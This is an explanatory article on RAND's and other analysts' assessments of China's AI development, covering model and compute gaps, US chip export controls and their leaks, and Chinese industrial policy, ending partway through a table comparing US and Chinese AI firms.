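# RAND's analyses of China's AI development and US-China AI competition

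## RAND's work on China's AI and three ways to measure the gap

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization that studies public policy for governments and other clients. It grew out of a 1940s project for the US military's air arm, and defense is still a large part of its work. In recent years its analysts have written often about how capable China's artificial intelligence (AI) is, how far it trails American AI, and what the US government should do about it. They disagree, sometimes sharply, partly about policy and partly because "behind" can refer to the quality of a country's AI models, the computing power it owns, or how much its people and firms use AI.

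### Who writes the work and who pays for it

Most of RAND's writing on China and AI comes from its Global and Emerging Risks division. The division's main AI unit was the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) until November 2025, and papers from before then carry that name. RAND then merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The division also includes the China Research Center, which RAND announced in *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024). Blanchette, a specialist in Chinese politics, runs the center, which focuses on how Beijing makes decisions, China's domestic problems, and the nonmilitary side of US-China competition, including science and technology investment. RAND also has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that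 matches people across most cognitive tasks).

RAND as a whole gets its money mainly from the US government. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025. About $185 million of that, or 39 percent, came from the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, the Air Force and the Army. Contributions and foundation grants came to about $91 million, and private companies paid less than $3 million.

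The work on China and AI can have quite different funding. According to the funding note in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), TASP initiated that project itself and paid for it with "income from operations and gifts from philanthropic supporters". One such supporter is Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funds this area because it worries about the risks of advanced AI. According to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, it gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He put some of it toward a new center for China studies. A further $6 million followed in August 2024, which Matheny allocated to TASP, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

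So some of the money comes from people who already think advanced AI may be very powerful and very dangerous, and a reader may want to keep that in mind when a RAND paper takes AGI seriously. RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias whoever the sponsor is, and the range of opinion in its papers is some evidence for this. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which TASP paid for in part with philanthropic gifts, argues that Washington's national security circles are wrong to picture the competition as a sprint to AGI.

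### Reports, expert insights and commentary

Research reports are RAND's most formal product. Internal and external reviewers read them before publication, and they normally set out their data and methods at length. The "expert insights" papers are shorter and quicker, and RAND describes the series as presenting "perspectives on timely policy issues". It includes several of the most important papers on China's AI, among them *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* and *Full Stack*, a 2025 paper on Chinese industrial policy. These papers can contain careful empirical work, but their recommendations are the writers' own arguments. Commentary is opinion writing under an analyst's own name, often for a newspaper or magazine. It is useful for learning what an analyst thinks, but much less useful as independent support for a number.

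Kyle Chan was the lead author of *Full Stack*, which he wrote with Gregory Smith, Jimmy Goodrich, Gerard DiPippo and Konstantin Pilz. He had become a fellow at the Brookings Institution by April 2026, when he gave a statement to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan 2026). The testimony is good evidence of how his thinking developed, but it isn't a RAND product.

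### Models, compute and use

The *model gap* is how far the best Chinese frontier models trail the best American ones. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Analysts usually express the gap in months, by finding how long ago an American model first reached the top Chinese model's current score.

The *compute gap* is the difference between the two countries' total AI computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialized chips in large data centers. A company needs compute to train a model, which involves adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and again every time a customer asks the model something. A lab that is short of chips can therefore run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users. The compute gap is far wider than the gap in models. Dan Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and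 China*, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.

US export controls affect this second gap by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips, the memory those chips need and the machines that make them. As Chan recounts, the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and blocked Chinese purchases of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Biden administration added broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and extended them in 2023.

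The third gap is in *use*, or how far AI has spread into the everyday work of firms, governments and consumers. RAND's analysts call this diffusion. It has no natural unit of measurement, and a country could lead in it with second-best models.

Open-weight models weaken the link between building the best AI and having the most users. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Most leading American models are closed, so customers pay to send them questions but can't download them, while many leading Chinese developers give their weights away. Chan told the committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, even while trailing in performance by "several months or more". Downloads measure how popular Chinese models are with developers,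 including those in Silicon Valley, but not how much AI Chinese factories or hospitals use.

### The "modest" lead of 2020

Waltzman, Ablon and colleagues compared the United States and China in an earlier RAND report for the US Air Force, *Maintaining the Competitive Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020). They wanted to establish how large the American lead was and what the Air Force would have to do to keep it. They warned that if China's AI plan succeeded, China would gain a substantial military advantage over the United States and its allies.

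Ho reports in *US has ‘modest’ lead over China in artificial intelligence* that they judged the United States to have a "modest" lead as of early 2020, mainly because of its edge in advanced semiconductors. They also found that Beijing's sustained attention to AI and China's large population, which promised very large data sets, had narrowed the gap substantially. In a passage Ho quotes, they linked military competition to civilian AI, writing that the prospects for staying ahead of the Chinese military depend on keeping the edge in AI "at the national level".

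The part about semiconductors has held up well. Waltzman and colleagues identified the advantage the October 2022 export controls try to preserve more than two years before those controls were introduced. The part about population looks weaker now, because today's large models learn mostly from text and code that developers in either country can collect, and the shortage Chinese labs complain about is of chips. "Modest" was a judgment about two national AI sectors as a whole, so it can't be converted into months and compared with the figures analysts quote today.

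### The model gap in late 2026

The lowest current estimate of the gap, about three months, comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best public model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

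Even for this one model and index, 93 days isn't the only defensible figure. The lag was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and measuring on that date gives a lag of 52 days. That day, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi second among current models, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 came out less than three weeks later. A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release and then drops, so anyone can get a smaller number by measuring on a launch day or a larger one by waiting.

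The research group Epoch AI arrived at a figure twice as large in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), which ranked models on cybersecurity tests alone. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, with the closed frontier by then at 171. They add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison dates from October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

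Chinese models may not be weaker at hacking than at other things, even though Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of only four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model from June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, while its cyber ability matched one from February 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but seven months behind on long exercises in simulated networks. The length of the task may therefore matter more than the subject. But this is evidence from one model in one field, and the cyber results conflict, so any single figure calls for caution.

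Estimates of the gap also differ depending on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put open models roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to public test questions. If so, public benchmarks understate the gap. The post is older than the models discussed here, so the size of the difference may have changed.

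Estimates of the gap are also statistically noisy. Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026, but its uncertainty range for one model, Kimi K2.6, spanned 11 points, from 148 to 159. Some of that error probably affects every model alike and cancels out in a comparison, but some may not.

Most of these figures describe open-weight models, but some of those, such as Amazon's Ergo, are American, and some Chinese models are closed. Using open-weight models as a proxy for Chinese ones seems to make little difference, at least on the evidence from late 2025. In data from Epoch AI, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored practically the same as its best open-weight model. Epoch also compared the countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

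In November 2026, Wang estimated that American labs lead Chinese labs by six to nine months, which is close to that average. He doesn't show a calculation, so readers can't tell why his estimate is two or three times Raschka's. The difference may arise because Wang compares labs, whereas Raschka compares products on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That applies to Moonshot too, and nobody outside the companies knows which side's private models are further ahead of its released ones.

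Three months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between publicly available models on broad public benchmarks. For long tasks and tests that developers haven't seen, six months or more is probably more accurate. None of this evidence supports the claim that China has caught up or that the US leads by several years.

### Three lines of argument

The value of a lead of that size depends on what one expects it to achieve, and RAND's analysts disagree about this. One view is that the real American advantage is computing power, which the United States should protect with export controls. Another is that the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most from it, whoever reaches AGI first. A third is that the race is itself dangerous, and that Washington should cooperate with Beijing on a limited set of problems while still competing.

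These lines of argument run through RAND's publications, but RAND has not adopted any of them as an official position, and the same analyst can hold parts of more than one. Chan, for instance, told Congress that export controls are "a critical policy tool" that has slowed China's AI in the near term, but said in the same testimony that most of Washington's effort should go elsewhere.

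## The view that computing power is the real US advantage

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, and reported that training it had cost only $5.6 million. It soon released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, at about 4 percent of the cost of OpenAI's comparable model, o1. US technology shares fell sharply, and some commentators concluded that export controls on AI chips had failed.

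Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim drew the opposite conclusion that February in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Heim, who led the compute research at TASP, broadened the argument in May in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). They argue that computing power is the real American advantage, that it matters more than whose model tops a leaderboard, and that Washington keeps letting that advantage shrink. Both pieces are commentary, so their numbers need checking against other sources.

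### Why China can match a model and still trail

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 but didn't think this would do much to decide the competition. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far less compute overall can still devote enough of it to a few priority projects.

As an invented example, suppose a flagship model needs 100,000 chips, and one country has 6 million chips while another has 1 million. Both can train the model, but the first then has 5.9 million chips left for every other lab, experiment and customer, while the second has 900,000. Heim compares chips to factory equipment, because a firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products, and each unit costs more.

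A compute shortage limits how many companies a country can keep at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many people can use those models. Heim compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them. On this view, a Chinese model that equals the best American one doesn't show that export controls have failed, because the controls mainly limit how much AI China can build and run.

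If parity doesn't count against the controls but a persistent American lead counts in their favor, the gap between American and Chinese models isn't really a test of them. The fair tests are how much compute China has, where it comes from, and whether Chinese labs can serve their customers.

Heim did think the controls might eventually affect the best models too. Leading training runs used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands by 2025. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s, which are leading chips from the American company Nvidia. The Huawei chips would have a larger electricity bill and be much harder to make work together.

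### Six times or ten times

A chart in Heim's commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1, but Heim writes beside it that the United States has "roughly 10 times more compute capacity". He uses the same phrase in the original version, published in ChinaTalk as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, and explains the difference in neither. He may have discounted Chinese chips for their weaker software or used a different count, but that is a guess.

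Other estimates of the gap are both higher and lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American share of advanced AI chips at 75 percent in 2024 and the Chinese share at 15 percent, a ratio of five. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts compute by where the chips end up. It estimates that 72 percent of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven. Counting by owner gives a much bigger gap. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies hold over 70 percent of the world's AI compute and all Chinese companies together hold just over 5 percent, a ratio of about fourteen.

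That last count excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere estimates at roughly a third of China's total. Adding the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent and lower the ratio to about nine to one. So ten to one is defensible on some definitions, but six or seven to one is the better figure for chips located in each country, and the one Heim's own chart supports. His argument holds at either ratio, though the lower one would reduce the claimed "10x more AI workers" to six or seven times more.

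### What DeepSeek's efficiency does to the gap

Lin and Heim see DeepSeek's savings as part of a long trend. They write that over 12 years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve 18 times in 12 years, to about 1/262,000 of the original amount.

Hardware performance for the same cost also doubles every two years. One of their examples roughly matches the two rates combined. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. Four years at their rates would give a 64-fold saving from algorithms and a fourfold saving from hardware, or 256-fold in all. GPT-4 was 21 months old when V3 came out, and on the algorithmic trend the compute needed to match it would have fallen about sixfold by then. A cheap model of that quality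 was impressive, but it fit the historical trend.

A lab can use an efficiency gain to reproduce an old capability with fewer chips, or to build something better with the chips it already has. American labs can build better models on a larger scale, using DeepSeek's published methods or similar ones they had already found and kept private. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a lab with 10,000 chips works as if it had 20,000, and a lab with 200,000 works as if it had 400,000. The ratio is still twenty to one, so efficiency alone preserves the larger lab's advantage but doesn't increase it. How much that advantage matters depends on whether extra compute keeps producing better models.

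Lin and Heim think access to compute matters for two reasons. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improve with more compute, both in training and when answering. Labs also have to run many experiments, most of which they discard, before settling on a final recipe. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* likewise argues that efficiency gains make access to compute matter more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

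This is a good argument about who stays ahead, but it gives less reason to think a particular dangerous ability can be kept out of China. The compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so a lab with few chips can eventually reach it.

### What holds Chinese chips back

A chip's power depends first on how finely its maker can print transistors. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, which limits SMIC, the Chinese company that makes chips for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

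Huawei can compensate by using bigger pieces of silicon, called dies, or by joining more of them together. But a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimeters to about 400, probably because too many of the larger dies made by SMIC would have been defective.

Memory is currently the tighter limit. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. The processor has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly while generating an answer, so slow memory leaves a fast processor idle much of the time. China makes little HBM. Half of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 probably use slower, more plentiful memory, which makes them better suited to reading a user's question than to writing the reply. If Huawei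 has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Software widens the gap further. Nvidia's programming tools are far more mature than Huawei's, so developers can get closer to the rated speed of Nvidia's chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

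### Where the controls leaked

Lin and Heim blame much of China's progress on careless enforcement. The October 2022 rules let Nvidia alter its restricted chips slightly and sell them to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 matched the computing performance of the banned H100, and DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. Lin and Heim write that the Commerce Department saw the mistake within a month. Gregory Allen, a specialist on AI policy, told Congress that former officials said the department realized it in December 2022. The department didn't fix the mistake until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, though the figure covers more than these two chips.

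The biggest single failure involved TSMC, which made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimates that they equal roughly 1 million H100s, which is about right. A 910C contains two dies, so 3 million dies would make 1.5 million chips. At 60 percent of an H100 each, those chips would equal about 900,000 H100s, assuming every die worked and Huawei had memory for them all.

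China had a good deal of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because of another delay. News of a planned US ban on HBM sales got out in July 2024, but the ban didn't come until December, and Chinese firms stockpiled HBM in the meantime. Nvidia could also still sell China the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance, but the H20's fast memory made it well suited to running reasoning models. Heim adds that Chinese companies under US sanctions built physical bridges to neighboring facilities that weren't sanctioned, so that they could use the chipmaking equipment inside.

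Heim took smuggling too lightly. He wrote that the TSMC dies far outnumbered even the highest estimates of smuggled chips, which were typically in the tens of thousands. Epoch AI now estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about two-thirds of Heim's estimate for all the TSMC dies. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

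Because of this history, Lin and Heim wanted Washington to ban the H20 and similar chips with fast memory, and to update its rules before Chinese buyers could stockpile chips. They also wanted more money and staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, including people who understand chip hardware and can detect violations. In the May commentary, Heim added that the government should learn what the controls achieve and use the compute advantage to spread AI through the American economy.

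### Do the controls backfire?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the main objection, which is that "scarcity fosters innovation." It argues that Chinese engineers have to find cleverer methods for problems American engineers can solve by adding chips, and that once China can also make its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the methods.

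Lin and Heim reply that American companies also work hard on efficiency, and that a lab short of compute can't run many experiments or scale up what it finds. If scarcity produced better AI, they say, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. That last point is weaker than it looks, since startups are also short of money and staff. Not everyone at RAND agrees with Lin and Heim. A March 2025 RAND newsletter reported the view of two other analysts, Carter Price and Brien Alkire, that limits on chips had pushed firms like DeepSeek to optimize, which lowered their costs.

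The two positions are compatible because scarcity can push Chinese labs toward efficiency and still leave them worse off than they would be with more chips. DeepSeek's own complaints suggest that this has happened. Heim and Huang argued in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was premature in January 2025 to call them ineffective.

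The stronger objection concerns China's chip industry. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the main effect of export controls has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation.

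But CSIS, a Washington think tank, has also published the best counterargument. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Beijing was funding its own chip-equipment makers years before any serious controls, and that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no controls. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, adds that China already knows Washington could cut it off at any time, so relaxing the rules now wouldn't persuade it to stop building its own industry. This seems right about Beijing's intentions, but controls could still make Chinese customers, who would otherwise prefer Nvidia, more willing to buy from Huawei.

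### The forecasts after a year and a half

China did not match American models in 2025. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from 2026, puts the US lead at seven months, and even the smallest late-2026 estimate is about three months. Heim therefore overestimated China on the part of his argument he considered less important. The CFR piece supports the part he considered more important, since DeepSeek priced V4 low but lacked the compute to serve it to many customers, which made the price irrelevant for the time being.

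Lin and Heim's claim that Huawei was uncompetitive and falling behind has mostly held up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's expected output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Ascend 950 has roughly half the computing performance of an H100, and on paper Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as powerful as the Ascend 950, a much wider gap than the three to one Heim described.

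Huawei has still made more chips than some experts expected. McGuire's middle estimate for 2025 was 400,000, and he treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. Much of that output depended on the leaks, since a teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026, so production in 2027 will be the first good measure of how many chips China can make on its own.

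Some of the evidence favors Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's in performance per dollar on work limited by memory speed. Lin and Heim took DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia as a sign that Chinese chips were weak, but Bresnick reports that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has since trained a model on Chinese chips.

### From selling the H200 to policing the cloud

Washington meanwhile did much of what Lin and Heim had warned against. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a June 2025 truce over rare earths in which the United States agreed to allow licensed sales of the H20 again. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would approve the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China an amount of compute in 2026 that it could not make for itself in a year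 until 2028 or 2029. New licensing rules followed in January, while members of Congress were trying to restrict Chinese access to American chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these mixed signals.

As of June 2026, according to Bresnick, Beijing had not approved H200 imports and had told data center operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Turning down compute looks strange if it is as decisive as Heim thinks. McGuire thinks China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Bresnick sees a two-track policy in which China builds its own industry while its companies keep using American chips, many of them in data centers abroad.

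Renting chips abroad was legal, and Lin and Heim had said little about it beyond mentioning that Chinese companies were building data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) released a rule on November 15 that now covers it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a license, except for qualifying American-owned users. The rule also makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to use foreign factories, as Huawei's proxy did. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a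 license, so the rule's effects won't be clear before 2027.

Lin and Heim wanted to strengthen BIS, but BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. More engineers at BIS would not have prevented the pause. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, after the story broke.

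Rhodium Group also estimates that the compute gap would double from six times to twelve times in 2027 if Washington blocked smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licenses. By 2030, it would reach seventeen times if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly, but fall to five times if it grew quickly. Under a looser policy that sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies, the 2030 gap would be five times with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking and three times with fast growth.

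Given these figures, the backfire argument has to be very strong to justify looser controls. Even if strict controls were the only reason Chinese chipmaking grew quickly, and looser ones would have kept it slow, the United States would be five times ahead in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have given it a much larger lead in the years before.

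## The view that using AI widely matters more than reaching AGI first

A second group of papers starts from the premise that compute makes a country richer or stronger only when people use it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes this case most directly. It describes an "AI diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI that one country wins within a few years, and most of the paper is about how the United States should carry out a national strategy for spreading AI.

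Wide use of AI could raise a country's output more than a better model would. If one country's AI raises the output of each worker who uses it by 15 percent, but only a fifth of workers use it, total output rises by 3 percent. If a rival's weaker AI adds only 10 percent but reaches three-fifths of workers, the rival's output rises by 6 percent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a historical version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the book argues that leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how well a country spreads new technologies.

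Other analysts see the sprint to AGI as only part of the competition. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organizations, and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) measures the marathon of AI adoption by net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that measure, a country could deploy AI faster than its rival and still fall behind if its deployment caused enough harm.

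### China's policy from chips to applications

China is the obvious test of the idea that AI competition is a marathon, because its government seems to treat it as one. In *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined China's policies for each layer of the AI industry and whether they will work. They think state support can help most with chips, energy and talent.

Beijing wants a chip supply chain that can survive American sanctions. It pursues this mainly through a state investment fund known as the Big Fund. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists three funding rounds of $21.8 billion, $29 billion (2019) and $47.5 billion (2024), or about $98 billion in all. The first round backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several equipment and materials suppliers. Export controls still limit what this money can achieve. Chan and colleagues point out that a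 company short of compute has to choose between improving its models now and making itself less vulnerable to future sanctions.

China's energy and data center policy centers on a National Integrated Computing Network, which uses renewable power in the western provinces to add computing capacity. According to *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025), the network has suffered from poorly built data centers. Electricity is a Chinese strength, but it can't make up for a lack of chips.

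Local governments have set up labs, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, to do basic research, train researchers, and help create industry standards. The state also subsidizes compute for model developers. Policymakers and companies both favor open-source models, which they hope will spread quickly and draw developers away from American platforms. In applications, the emphasis is on "hard tech" such as robotics and industrial automation.

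Beijing also set up an AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025 to invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Maginative's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* reports that some of the fund's money comes from the third round of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds' totals would count some money twice.

These sums look small next to American corporate spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 80 times the $8.2 billion fund. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or under $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Most of the growth in Chinese AI comes from private firms, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They expect China to remain "at least a close second" to the United States,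 with state support adding talent and capital to an already strong industry. They also find waste, for example in how chips are allocated to companies.

### Productivity or AGI

Chan writes that Chinese policymakers want a resilient AI industry that raises productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and aren't focused on winning a race to AGI. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, most clearly DeepSeek.

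Chinese references to "general AI" are easy to misread in translation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that China uses the term for systems with broad abilities across many fields. China's goals for these systems are developmental, such as higher manufacturing productivity, and it prioritizes tailoring models to particular industries. A Chinese plan that promotes general AI may therefore have little to do with matching or surpassing the human mind.

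Public documents may understate China's interest in AGI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds little public sign that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. But it also says Chinese technologists have reasons not to promote AGI even if they privately expect it, because the Communist Party sees it as a possible source of political instability. The spending figures are better evidence, since a government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would probably be putting far more money into frontier training than Beijing seems to be.

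Whether China is ahead in using AI depends on the layer of the AI stack. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and as the leader in energy, and the United States and its partners as dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, and digital applications and services. It rates models as a tie, which is generous to China given that Chinese models were three months or more behind in late 2026. China's strength in devices fits its interest in robots and factories, but office workers mostly use AI through applications and services, where the United States and its partners are well ahead.

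### The economy the AI has to work in

DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, show that it has become harder for China's government to pay for putting AI in every industry. Local budgets tightened after about 2021 or 2022, and direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or fallen since peaking around 2022. Beijing now relies more on mandates, targeted credit and investment funds, which move much of the cost onto firms and banks. DiPippo and his coauthors leave open whether this approach is more efficient or only adds to unfunded obligations.

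The investment funds also have problems. Local governments often limit where a fund can invest, officials pick projects for political reasons, and some of the money is lost to corruption. Many funds also have short time horizons, which are a poor fit for chip factories. Beijing is tightening its oversight, but DiPippo and colleagues doubt that oversight alone will help, because these flaws come from how the funds are set up.

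AI is less exposed to some of this than heavy industry. Beijing keeps state-owned companies in upstream and security-sensitive sectors and leaves AI, electric vehicles, biotechnology and drones mainly to private firms. It steers those firms with incentives, official designations, party organizations inside the companies and small state shareholdings. Firms steered this way may learn to please officials instead of customers.

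Their most important finding for the diffusion argument is that industrial policy doesn't fix China's weak demand and slow productivity growth. AI could raise productivity, but it might make the demand problem worse by increasing output without creating more buyers. China already has a manufacturing trade surplus of roughly 10 percent of GDP. If its factories keep producing more than the country buys, they have to export the rest, and other governments are increasingly likely to respond with tariffs. So China could do very well at putting AI into manufacturing and still benefit less as a country than one would expect from the productivity gains.

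### What 1,181 AI firms build

In August 2026 RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, which compares the two countries' AI industries firm by firm. According to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, the researchers started with 26,629 candidates from career records, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept for-profit firms that are headquartered in either country and develop core AI in-house, and dropped those that only install other firms' models or supply data or compute. They also required direct evidence, such as a named model or a technical paper. That left 743 American and 438 Chinese firms.

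AI agents, running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched for information on each firm and filled in its characteristics. Human reviewers checked 25 randomly chosen firms without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers dropped any characteristic on which the reviewers and the AI often disagreed, and agreement on the rest was above 90 percent. But 25 firms out of 1,181 is a small sample, which can easily miss an error that affects only one kind of company.

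The two industries look alike in their basic technology. About 19 percent of firms in each country develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. In the United States, 28 percent of firms use transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, compared with 27 percent in China. The study found no sign that the United States was relying entirely on transformers while China tried other designs, as some American observers had feared. But the researchers couldn't determine the architecture for 56 percent of the American firms or 68 percent of the Chinese ones, so the matching percentages are weak evidence that the industries are alike.

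Products are easier to observe than model designs, and the differences in products are large. The percentages in the table come from Huxiu's two accounts of the study, one of which is *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026). The approximate numbers of firms are each percentage multiplied by the sample size.

| Product or field | US firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% (about 455) | 26% (about 115) |
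| Humanoid robots | 2% (15) | 12% (55) |
| Ground robots | 16% (120) | 24% (105) |
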